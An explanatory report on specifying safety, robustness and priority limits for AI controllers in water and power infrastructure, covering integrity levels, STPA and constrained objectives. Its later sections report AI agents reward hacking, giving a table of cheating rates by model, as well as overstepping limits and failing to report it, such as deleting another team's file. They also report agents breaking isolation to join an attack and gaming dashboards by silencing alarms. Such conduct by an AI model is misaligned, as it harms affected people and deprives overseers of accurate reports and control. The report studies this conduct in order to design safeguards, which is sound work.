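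Averages can hide the cases that matter, especially for timeliness. A model that normally answers in a fifth of a second but occasionally takes 30 seconds has a good average response time. It would suit the tank, where levels change by centimetres a minute, but would be useless after a sudden loss of generation, when a grid's frequency can reach a dangerous level in under two seconds.

The AI's availability also differs from that of the service. Suppose an AI drops out ten times a year and the fallback fails to take over one time in 100. Customers then lose their supply about once in ten years, even though the AI looks unreliable. An AI that works 99.9 per cent of the time but has no fallback leaves them without supply for almost nine hours a year.

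An unpredictable controller may still be safe. For example, the AI at Yokkaichi kept its column stable even when its use of the valves worried staff. But staff who cannot tell a good but unusual decision from a fault will sometimes intervene at the wrong moment.

Before setting a robustness target, someone has to define which conditions count as usual. Khlaaf borrows the operational design domain from automated driving, where it describes the conditions a system was designed to work in. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The tank's domain might be a draw of 2 to 6 cubic metres a minute, one working pump and a level sensor accurate to 5 centimetres. Any failure rate the vendor quotes applies only within those bounds, and leaving them is a reason to hand over to the fallback.

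Resistance to manipulation needs its own measure because an attacker deliberately looks for the rare conditions that cause failure, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the rate under attack. If an attacker can shift the level reading by up to half a metre, an override that acts at 3.5 and 9.5 metres still protects the true limits of 3 and 10. If the attacker can make the sensor show any value at all, no margin is wide enough, and the operator needs a second sensor that the attacker cannot reach. The operator therefore has to specify the assumed attacker as well as the AI. A draft that NIST (2026) published on 9 November could help. It classifies attacks on AI agents by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

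Traceability starts with logs, in which CISA and its partners advise operators to record the AI under its own identity, distinct from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or the AI stopped a pump. The guidance distinguishes traceability from explainability, which concerns the reasons for a particular decision. In an HSToday column, Bailey accepts that a neural network may remain opaque, as long as the records show what the system did and why it appeared to do so.

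Most of these measures are easy to leave vague. CISA's example, a fictional AI that predicts generator failures, limits data traffic to 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth but requires only that false alarms be "rare", which an operator cannot test.

### Staying in the safe set, in symbols

Let xₖ be the state of the process at step k, uₖ the controller's action and wₖ a disturbance, such as customer demand. The next state is

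xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ).

If S is the safe set, a part C of it is invariant under control when, for every x in C, there is a permitted action u such that

f(x, u, w) is in C for every disturbance w that can occur.

A process that starts in C can then stay there indefinitely. Being in S is a weaker condition, because a state may satisfy every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

If the tank's pump can deliver at least as much as customers can ever draw, the whole range from 3 to 10 metres is invariant, because the controller can run the pump at full power near the bottom and switch it off near the top. But if the pump delivers at most 5 cubic metres a minute and a heatwave can push the draw to 8, the level falls 6 centimetres a minute even with the pump at full power, and no starting level is safe if the heatwave can last indefinitely. If the operator knows that such a surge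 lasts no more than an hour, the level can fall by up to 3.6 metres, so it must be at least 6.6 metres when the surge begins. The 3.2 metres that the controller maintained to save electricity was inside the safe set but far below this reserve.

An invariant set requires a bound on every disturbance, and sometimes nobody can give one. A chance constraint replaces the guarantee with a probability:

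P(xₖ is in S for every step k from 0 to N) ≥ 1 − δ,

where N is the number of steps and δ is the risk the operator accepts over the whole period. The words "for every step" matter a great deal. A vendor might instead promise that the level is within limits in any given hour with probability 99.9 per cent. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so this promise allows almost nine bad hours annually. If the hours were independent, the chance of a year without any would be about 1 in 6,400.

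Equipment that waits for trouble, like the tank's float switch, needs a different measure. Its probability of failure on demand is

PFD = P(the protection fails, given that the process needs it).

A switch can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and staff test the switch at intervals of length T, each failure stays hidden for T/2 on average, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λT/2 when λT is small. If a switch fails once in 100 years on average and staff test it annually, its PFD is 0.01 × 1/2, or 1 in 200. Testing it every five weeks reduces this to about 1 in 2,000.

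### Which properties come first

In any process where leaving the safe set can hurt people, staying in it is the highest-priority safety property. The order of the other properties depends mainly on whether the process can stop safely.

If a chemical plant's contents are harmless once its feed valves close, stopping the plant costs money but endangers nobody. The operator can then treat availability as a commercial matter and focus on a fast shutdown that no attacker or faulty controller can block. Robustness matters less than elsewhere because the plant can stop whenever conditions look unfamiliar.

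A city's water supply has no comparable option. Without water, hospitals cannot work normally and firefighters cannot use hydrants, so an interruption is itself an accident. Availability therefore ranks alongside the physical limits. Graceful degradation also becomes a higher priority, since low pressure for everyone is usually better than no water for half the city. The AI or its fallback also has to cope with more unusual conditions. Air traffic control has even stricter requirements, because aircraft already in flight cannot wait.

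An operator that defines "fail-safe" as "switch everything off" protects the tank from overflowing but not from running empty.

The difference also affects how readily a system should stop on a warning. If an accident would do harm H, stopping does harm C, and the warning is genuine with probability p, stopping is worthwhile when

pH > C, or p > C/H.

CISA advises operators to compare an AI's false alarms with the base rate of true ones. Suppose a real emergency arises once in ten years and the AI gives a false alarm once a month. The AI then gives 120 false alarms for each real one, so p, the probability that an alarm is real, is about 0.8 per cent. If an accident at the chemical plant would be 1,000 times as harmful as a shutdown, the plant should stop whenever p exceeds 0.1 per cent, which means shutting down at every alarm. If cutting off the city's water does a fifth of the harm of the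 accident it might prevent, the threshold is 20 per cent, so staff need to confirm an alarm from the same detector before acting on it.

Predictability and traceability usually rank lower because they prevent harm indirectly, by helping people maintain the other properties. But predictability belongs near the top when staff must approve each action, because approval adds little protection if the person giving it cannot anticipate what a command will do.

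### Surviving the loss of any one component

Electricity grids have long had a rule for the case where stopping does harm. Under the N−1 criterion, staff must run the grid so that it can lose any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without overloading the others or starting a cascade. In its simplest form, the rule requires that

|F(l, k)| ≤ Fmax(l) for every remaining line l and every single loss k,

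where F(l, k) is the flow on line l after component k fails and Fmax(l) is the most that line can carry. There are similar conditions for voltage and frequency.

Two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, can therefore safely carry only 100 between them, since either might have to carry everything. Three such lines can safely carry 200. The spare capacity isn't needed until a line fails, so an AI that minimises cost will use it unless the operator writes the rule into its constraints. After a component fails, staff rearrange the grid so that it could survive another loss. Protecting the grid against two simultaneous losses at all times would be much more expensive and harder to check, because a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs.

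This rule is hard to apply to an AI. Losing the AI is easy to handle if the fallback works. But a faulty AI may keep running and issue bad commands, and one that controls several breakers can remove several lines at once. If a utility installs the same model at 50 substations, a single bad update could affect all of them. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several things fail together because they depend on the same thing. A list that counts only physical equipment will miss it. The operator can add two cases to the list, one in which every copy of the AI stops and one in which every copy issues the worst command it has authority to give. If the grid cannot survive the second case, the AI has too much authority.

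### Integrity levels and a worked target

The N−1 rule ignores how likely each loss is, whereas functional safety standards start from frequencies. The main one, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. It assigns each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4.

| Level | Permitted failures, for functions needed once a year or less | Permitted dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
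|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, expresses the hourly failure rate for level 4 as one failure in 100,000 years. That corresponds to the strict end of the band, while the lenient end allows one in about 11,000 years.

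Operators can derive the level they need from the harm they are willing to tolerate. A common method in the process industries is layers of protection analysis, which Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, reduces to one line:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where each p is the probability that one layer of protection fails.

Suppose the tank stands above a row of houses and an overflow could kill someone. About once in ten years, something goes wrong with the ordinary level control and leaves the pump running. The operator will tolerate 5 fatal overflows in 100,000 years, or one in 20,000. With the float switch as the only protection, its probability of failure on demand can be at most

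(5 / 100,000) / (1 / 10) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

This falls in level 3. Testing the switch every five weeks, as described above, would bring it to that number. To qualify for the level, the switch would also have to meet rules for engineering, operation and maintenance, which Jahanian notes are stricter at higher levels.

The tolerable frequency is a choice about how much risk to impose on the people in the houses, so it cannot be calculated. Halving it to 2.5 in 100,000 years would leave the function in level 3, while cutting it to a tenth would require level 4.

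### An AI that errs once in 100

Suppose the operator proposes to protect the houses with an AI instead of the switch. The AI monitors the level, the pump and the weather, and in tests it recognises 99 per cent of dangerous situations. If a demand occurs every ten years and the AI fails in one demand out of 100, a fatal overflow would happen about once in 1,000 years, which is 20 times as often as the operator will tolerate. That accuracy would be excellent in a forecast, but it is on the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and the houses need level 3.

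Adding another layer can reduce the chance of a missed case, but Jahanian stresses that multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the event that starts the trouble. Under those conditions, if the AI misses 1 case in 100 and a float switch misses 1 in 20, both miss only 1 in 2,000. But if a stuck level sensor causes the overfilling and the AI reads that same sensor, the AI will miss nearly every such case. Analysts then need a method that represents shared causes, such as a fault tree.

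Even a small amount of sharing matters. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) assumes, conservatively, that 10 per cent of the failures of its redundant parts have a common cause. Apply that to two detectors that each fail once in 100 demands. If they were independent, both would fail once in 10,000. With the 10 per cent allowance, the probability is roughly

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

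or about 1 in 900, which misses the target. The assumption comes from mechanical switches. Two copies of one neural network, with the same training and the same inputs, would probably share almost all their mistakes, so the second copy would add very little.

The calculation changes if the AI controls the pump and the float switch remains as protection. An AI that sets the speed every five minutes and errs once in 100 decisions makes about three errors a day. Most are harmless, because even a complete stop lowers the level by only 40 centimetres before the next decision. The target for the switch depends on how often the errors add up to a dangerous demand. If the AI overfills the tank once a year instead of once in ten years, the switch must fail in no more than 1 of 20,000 demands, which is level 4. A new controller can therefore make existing protection inadequate, so an operator that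 certified its switch years ago has to redo the calculation when it installs the AI.

Some targets carry assumptions about who is in control. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours from any one cause. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, written around 2000, traces the figure to European certification advice. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million hours, system failures caused about a tenth of them, and a typical design had perhaps 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic:

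(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The other nine-tenths came from human error, weather and similar causes. The calculation was based on the assumption that pilots deal with the outside world while the systems pass on their commands. An autonomous system takes over some of the pilots' dealings with the weather and the runway, so the figure for system failures no longer covers everything the system might get wrong.

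Harper also doubts that such a system can reach one in a billion, even if its internal decisions are perfect. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed too fast at Warsaw after controllers had misinformed the pilots about the wind. Its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels, so the braking system waited, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Harper defends this logic, arguing that uneven braking could have sent the aircraft off the side. If the environment can create situations with no good action, some risk will remain however well the system decides, and Harper suggests there is little point in pushing the risk of internal failure far below a tenth of that. If the tank's pump cannot meet demand in a heatwave, the operator would gain more from a bigger pump than from a better AI.

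### What NIST wants from AI in infrastructure

An operator cannot work out from this arithmetic what to require of the AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, sets out NIST's plan for guidance on this. The guidance would be a profile, a version of NIST's general AI risk framework for one field, and would help operators explain their needs to vendors and developers. The note lists four "stringent requirements" of critical infrastructure: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. It also calls for rigorous testing and for resistance to attack at every stage of the system's life.

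One of NIST's examples is a plant monitoring system that watches for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". These regions are close to Khlaaf's operational design domain. An optimisation system would degrade gracefully and alert supervisors as it did so. Robots and vehicles would have redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. A model that keeps a system stable would have performance guarantees that others can verify.

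The note does not define, rank or quantify the four requirements, so a utility could not put the list into a contract as it stands. It also does not mention that fail-safe operation and graceful degradation can conflict, since a fail-safe system gives up the service to protect people while a gracefully degrading one tries to keep some of it going.

No draft of the profile appears to have followed. NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), named after the term NIST now uses for AI, still listed the concept note after an update on 30 September 2026. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the general framework is also being revised, so the basis for the profile may change before the profile is published. For now, operators have to write the definitions themselves.

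### Determinism against statistical assurance

The case for requiring determinism is practical. If the same input in the same internal state always gives the same output, engineers can replay a failure from the log, find its cause and check that a correction worked. If a system makes random choices, a repeated test may pass without anyone knowing why.

But a deterministic system can still be wrong. Suppose the tank's AI is deterministic but always chooses the wrong speed when the draw exceeds 7 cubic metres a minute, and the right one otherwise. Its error rate then depends on the weather as well as on the AI. In a normal year the draw is that high 1 per cent of the time, so the AI gets 1 per cent of its decisions wrong. During a hot week both figures rise to 30 per cent.

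This example also shows the weakness of statistical assurance, which accepts a system because its measured failure rate is low enough. Khlaaf argues that the method suits hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they follow from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Testing switches more often lowers their probability of failure on demand because staff replace the broken ones, but inspecting the same network every five weeks does not change it. Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet quantify the failures of machine-learning systems as safety engineers do those of control equipment.

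The usual alternative for software is to follow the rigorous development techniques in IEC 61508 and similar standards. Khlaaf thinks that is not enough either, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Harper made a similar point about formal methods, which can prove that a program matches its specification but cannot show that the specified behaviour is right for the world. Harper's conclusion was more permissive. Flight control software relies on Newton's mechanics because the theory has survived a great many tests, even though nobody can prove it and physicists have superseded it. On this view, people can rely on an AI once it has survived enough attempts to make it fail. A target of 1 in 2,000 requires thousands of trials, which only count if their conditions resemble those in service.

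An operator can avoid much of this dispute by setting the AI a statistical target for cost and performance and assigning the safety target to a simple deterministic device. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) already covers conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment in this way, as well as AI inside a safety function. More detailed specifications are being developed, but the part with worked applications, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

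*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar design for cars, pairing a complex AI component with a simpler monitor and a verified safe state. Engineers would verify the monitor to a lower level than the whole function needs. They can do this only if they count some of the AI's own reliability toward the target. If an operator doesn't trust the AI's measured error rate, the monitor has to meet the full 1 in 2,000 target alone.

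The division works only where a simple device can recognise the danger. A float switch can detect high water, but no equally simple device can tell a person on a railway track from a shadow. In the railway case, the AI would have to be the safety function, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways do not currently use AI for such cases because lives are at stake. Harper advised engineers of the time to design the AI out if possible, to interlock it with conventional parts if not, and to withdraw from the project if neither would work. AI has improved enormously since then, but a more accurate model still needs evidence that it meets the target, and the railways' position suggests that they lack this evidence.

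### Control or resilience

Bailey would aim for resilience and quick recovery instead of perfect control. Engineering standards don't assume perfect control either, since they allow a level 3 function to fail once in 2,000 demands. Some of the safeguards Bailey recommends, including manual overrides and independent monitoring, are still control measures by Manheim and Homewood's definition because they act before the harm.

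There is still a real choice about where to spend money. Jahanian separates preventive functions, which make an accident less likely, from mitigation functions, which reduce the damage once it has happened. In a road tunnel, fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation are all mitigation. If risk is frequency multiplied by severity,

r = w × c,

then making accidents ten times rarer and making them ten times less harmful reduce the risk equally. Control works on w and resilience mostly on c.

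The equality is misleading when the worst outcome is irreversible. One accident a year with a harm of 1 and one accident in 1,000 years with a harm of 1,000 have the same product of frequency and harm, but few people living below a dam would regard them as equivalent. Jahanian's alternative test sets a tolerable frequency for each band of severity and requires the design to meet all of them. An operator that uses it cannot offset a rare catastrophe by handling many minor failures well. It has to rely mainly on prevention for the worst band and on resilience for frequent, repairable failures.

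Resilience needs targets too, and Bailey's HSToday column gives none. "Recover quickly" could become "restore half the customers within four hours and all of them within 24, without the AI". The target excludes the AI because one failure can disable several functions. In Jahanian's tunnel system, for example, some of the ten subsystems serve more than one mitigation function. Similarly, if the same AI runs a water network and plans its repair after a fault, a failure of the AI may deprive the operator of both control and the means of recovery.

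## Turning the operator's intentions into objectives and limits

Staff can act on a target such as "restore half the customers within four hours" because they already know much of what it leaves out. An AI works from a reward function, a quantity to minimize within set limits, or a typed instruction. Somebody has to put the unstated requirements into one of those forms, and the people with a stake in the service may disagree about what those requirements are.

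### Whose intentions count

"The operator" of a water system doesn't intend any single pump speed, because the people involved want different things. On a hot evening, management wants to wait for cheap night-time electricity before refilling the tank. Control-room staff would rather keep it nearly full, because they will have to deal with any pump failure. The regulator cares about pressure at the tap, customers want water and a low bill, and the people in the houses below don't want the tank to overflow.

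In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person as an open research question. Infrastructure has a partial answer, because its institutions already rank the parties. Licence conditions bind management, whose rules bind staff. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses air traffic control to show why such a ranking helps. If every airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land at Chicago at 5 pm. Controllers look after the traffic as a whole and keep aircraft apart, so some flights don't get their best route.

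For an AI, the ranking becomes a rule about who may change what. The regulator sets the minimum pressure, management chooses a cost objective within that limit, and staff adjust the pump within both. A sensible default lets each party tighten the limits set by those above it but not loosen them. Tightening a limit still has drawbacks. Lowering the tank's upper limit from 10 metres to 8 protects the houses but removes 100 cubic metres of reserve, or 25 minutes of supply.

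This settles who decides, but the people below the tank may still have had no say. Leveson and Thomas recommend that the operator first identify everyone with a stake, ask what each of them values, and list the loss of each of those things. Entries can come from management, regulations or customers, and the operator can rank the losses.

### From losses to limits

The list is the start of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for working out what a controller must not do from the outcomes people can't accept. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its constraints, whether or not any part has broken. That makes it useful for AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

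For the tank, the losses are death or injury, flood damage, and customers without water. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst outside conditions. Levels above 10 metres and below 3 metres are both hazards. "The sensor fails" is a cause rather than a hazard, and "the level is unsafe" is too vague to test. The analysts then restate the hazards as a constraint that the level must stay between 3 and 10 metres. They also write down what must happen if the system violates a constraint. If the level drops below 3 metres, for example, the system must detect this and keep the hospital supplied.

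The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Management sets rules for the staff, the staff instruct the AI, the AI commands the pump, and readings travel back up. Drawing the diagram can expose a fault straight away, such as the AI getting no signal confirming that the pump has started, or the staff and the AI both being able to set the pump's speed without seeing each other's commands.

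In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown in the table for a pump that delivers at most 5 cubic metres a minute. The AI makes a decision every five minutes. Customers normally draw between 2 and 6 cubic metres a minute, but in a heatwave they may draw 8 for up to an hour.

| How the command goes wrong | On the tank | Limit for the AI |
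|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The AI leaves the pump off below 3.6 metres | Run the pump whenever the level is below 3.6 metres |
| It causes harm when given | The AI runs the pump at full power above 9.7 metres | Never run at full power above 9.7 metres |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The AI starts refilling from 3.2 metres less than 170 minutes before a forecast surge | Start at least 170 minutes before the surge |
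| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI ends that refill before 6.6 metres | Continue until the level is 6.6 metres |

The numbers follow from how fast the tank fills and drains. Between decisions, the level falls 60 centimetres with the pump off and a draw of 6, and rises 30 centimetres with the pump at full power and a draw of 2. The tank needs 6.6 metres of water to last through an hour-long surge, and filling it to that level from 3.2 metres at 2 centimetres a minute takes 170 minutes.

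The AI that saved electricity by holding the tank at 3.2 metres would break the new limit on timing. The analysts found the missing reserve by asking a routine question about late commands, so nobody had to remember it. Leveson and Thomas say the four types cover every possible unsafe command. But analysts have to supply the contexts themselves, and one who never thinks of a heatwave will leave that row empty.

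The last step is to ask why each unsafe command might occur, and why a safe one might have no effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. The software worked as designed, but its model of the craft's state was wrong. A tank level sensor stuck at 6 metres would mislead the AI in the same way. This suggests another limit, that the AI must hand over to the fallback if the reading hasn't changed for ten minutes while the pump is at full power.

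Some hazards conflict. A chemical reactor exercise in Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* lists both releasing a toxic chemical and being unable to produce as hazards. Shutting the reactor down prevents the release but stops production. STPA reveals such conflicts, but the operator still has to specify which loss matters more in a form the AI can use.

### The problem as an equation

A standard way to combine a goal with limits is to look for the policy π that

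minimises E[Σ c(xₖ, uₖ)]

subject to E[Σ d(xₖ, uₖ)] ≤ D

and g(xₖ) ≤ 0 for every step k and every disturbance that can occur.

As before, xₖ is the state and uₖ is the action. The function c gives the cost of a step, such as the electricity bill, and d gives how much the step violates a limit, such as minutes of low pressure. D is the total violation allowed over the whole period. The function g is zero or negative whenever the process is within the safe set. For the tank, g(h) is the larger of 3 − h and h − 10.

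A limit on an expected value has the same flaw as multiplying frequency by harm, because an average of ten minutes without water a year could mean one 1,000-minute outage a century. Such a limit suits brief, repairable failures that customers can tolerate. An overflow that could kill someone needs a worst-case limit, if the operator can bound the disturbances.

An operator can put a limit into the AI's objective in three main ways.

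| Method | What the AI may trade away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty: each violation has a price | Anything, at that price | A violation looks optimal when avoiding it costs more |
| Hard limit: the AI may not cross it | Nothing that the limit covers | It gives no answer when every action crosses the limit |
| Strict priority order: the AI satisfies the most important aim first, then the next | Only the less important aims | A tiny gain at the top outweighs any loss below |

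Penalties are popular because they turn the whole problem into one number for the AI to minimise. But nobody knows in advance what price will produce the intended behaviour. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, recommends stating the limit and letting the algorithm find the price. In its simplest form, the algorithm updates the price λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d̂ − D)),

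where d̂ is the violation just measured and η is the step size. The price rises while the AI exceeds the allowance and falls when there is room to spare. In one of the paper's comparisons, this approach reached 84 per cent accuracy at the required limit, while the closest fixed penalty that met the limit reached 74 per cent. The task had nothing to do with infrastructure, but the paper's other argument applies there too. Training with a fixed penalty can end in a violation, and there is then no stated level against which anyone could notice it.

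*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) notes that a learned controller may choose unsafe actions while it explores or when conditions are new to it, even if the penalty for them is very large. Malik's simulated grid controller learned from a reward that penalised overloaded lines, but the hard limits on those lines were kept out of the reward, in a module that could reject the controller's actions.

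### Fifty megawatt-hours

Suppose an AI balances a grid during a heatwave. To serve the last 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) of the evening's demand, it would have to buy emergency power for 600,000 euros. The objective prices unserved energy at 10,000 euros per MWh. Cutting off a district that uses 50 MWh therefore costs

50 × 10,000 = 500,000 euros,

which is 100,000 less than serving it. The AI cuts off the district. Over five hours, 50 MWh is a steady 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 homes at one kilowatt each. The forecast was accurate and the arithmetic was right, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would not find one.

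A higher penalty only raises the market price above which the AI cuts off the district instead of buying power. At a penalty of 15,000 euros per MWh, the cut would cost 750,000 euros, so the AI would buy emergency power at 12,000 euros per MWh. But on a worse evening that power may go to 16,000 euros per MWh. Buying it would then cost 800,000 euros, and the AI would cut off the district again.

The operator could set the penalty for cutting supply above anything the market might charge, say at a million euros per MWh. That would act as a hard limit and distort the AI's other choices. A 50 MWh cut would then cost 50 million euros, so if the objective treats equipment damage only as a cost, the AI would burn out a transformer worth 20 million to avoid the cut.

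It makes sense to put some price on unserved energy, because power isn't worth buying at any cost and people can debate a stated figure. But a single price for every unit leaves out most of what people care about in a blackout. It treats five hours without power in one district as equal to a few minutes in many, and it doesn't distinguish a hospital from a car park. If the same district is always the easiest to disconnect, the AI will cut it off every time. Residents would call that unfair, and a regulator would probably agree.

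A hard limit of zero unserved energy solves the original case, because the AI must buy the 50 MWh. But if only 30 MWh are for sale, no action satisfies the limit, and an optimisation program will report that the problem has no solution. The software then does whatever a programmer chose for that case, perhaps years ago, such as repeating its last command or stopping. Meanwhile demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls, and automatic relays disconnect whichever customers they happen to serve.

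A hard limit therefore needs a rule for when the AI can't meet it. STPA has a place for this in its "if the hazard occurs, then" constraints, and a strict priority order is a natural way to write one:

1. Keep the grid's frequency within its limits.
2. Keep hospitals and water pumps supplied.
3. Leave as little energy unserved as possible.
4. Leave no area without power for more than an hour.
5. Spend as little as possible.

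The AI finds the smallest violation v* of the first aim that any action can achieve, keeps only the actions that achieve it, and repeats this with the remaining actions for each lower aim. In the example, it buys all 30 MWh for 360,000 euros and is still 20 MWh short, which is 4 megawatts for five hours. It can then cut off five areas that each use 4 megawatts, in turn, for an hour each.

Because the order puts cost last, the AI would pay 5 million euros to supply one more MWh. The operator can prevent this by adding a ceiling on the emergency price. The ceiling is again a price on unserved energy, but it applies only after the hospitals and the frequency are secure, and someone accountable has chosen it for that purpose. Penalties are a reasonable way to make trade-offs within limits, but they are a poor substitute for the limits.

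### When the objective is a sentence

An agent built on a language model receives much of its objective in words. A supervisor might type, "Keep the pumping bill under 300 euros a day this week." This instruction leaves out the reserve, the hospital and the alarms. An agent with enough tools might meet the target by postponing a costly pump test or changing an alarm threshold that keeps triggering extra pumping. The objective may also change with every shift, so the question of who may loosen a limit comes up daily rather than only once during design.

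Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* that nothing in a language model enforces the laws of power flow or the limits of a line, so it can write a fluent schedule that breaks them. They recommend using the model to interpret the request and choose the tools, a trusted solver to do the calculation, and a separate check to decide whether anyone sees the result. Their agent for scheduling electric vehicle charging matched the solver's optimum, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered. An agent for repairing grid cases that had violated their limits was less successful, fixing 17 out of 39, although it cut the total violations by about half.

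An agent can help turn a supervisor's intentions into objectives by translating the supervisor's sentence into a constrained problem for a solver. The supervisor can read the limits before the solver runs. But the solver enforces only the limits in the draft, and an agent that can also act without the solver can bypass them.

### How often agents depart from their instructions

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The security company Gray Swan measures something close to this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures for models further down the tracker's list.

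| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The samples are small, so differences between neighbouring models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

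One of the test cases resembles the pumping bill. An agent had to free up space in a cache that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. It broke a limit that a considerate colleague would have observed without being told.

Stating a limit does not ensure that a model will obey it. The UK's AI Security Institute counted an action as cheating only if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, and the institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for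 itself. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that many had joined an attack on an outside company.

The wording of the task and the behaviour of other agents also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents cheated. If an operator lets several agents read a common log, one agent's shortcut is likely to spread and could become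 a common-cause failure.

Reports from everyday use suggest that overstepping is more common than gaming a test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described online. A language model labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness, 17.2 per cent as destructive actions and 6.0 per cent as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the incidents, and people post about failures more than about routine use, so these figures don't measure how often agents misbehave.

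### From software tasks to plants

None of these experiments took place in a working plant. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such a model will be a bigger problem where the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new task after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent after seeing an empty record.

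These percentages don't show how often an agent would cheat in a control room, because a test for cheating has to offer a way to cheat, and many control-room tasks may not. A software task usually ends with an automatic check that an agent can fool, whereas a false report doesn't change the amount of water in a tank. But an operator that judges its agent by a dashboard has created a similar check. If the agent can recalibrate the level sensor or silence an alarm, it can make the dashboard look better without improving the water supply.

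Agents sometimes break limits that they have read and can restate. This finding applies to infrastructure because it is a property of the models, and an operator would be using the same models. The specific rates don't carry over in the same way. It would be wrong to use 0.8 per cent as the probability of failure on demand in a safety calculation, or to assume that a plant agent would cheat half the time because Grok 4.7 did in these scenarios. The operator should therefore treat a written instruction as a request and enforce the important limits somewhere the agent has no access. A model with a low rate is still worth choosing, since the safeguards will have to stop it less often. But the rate applies only to the version tested. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and a vendor's update could as easily raise the rate.

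### Getting the unstated limits written down

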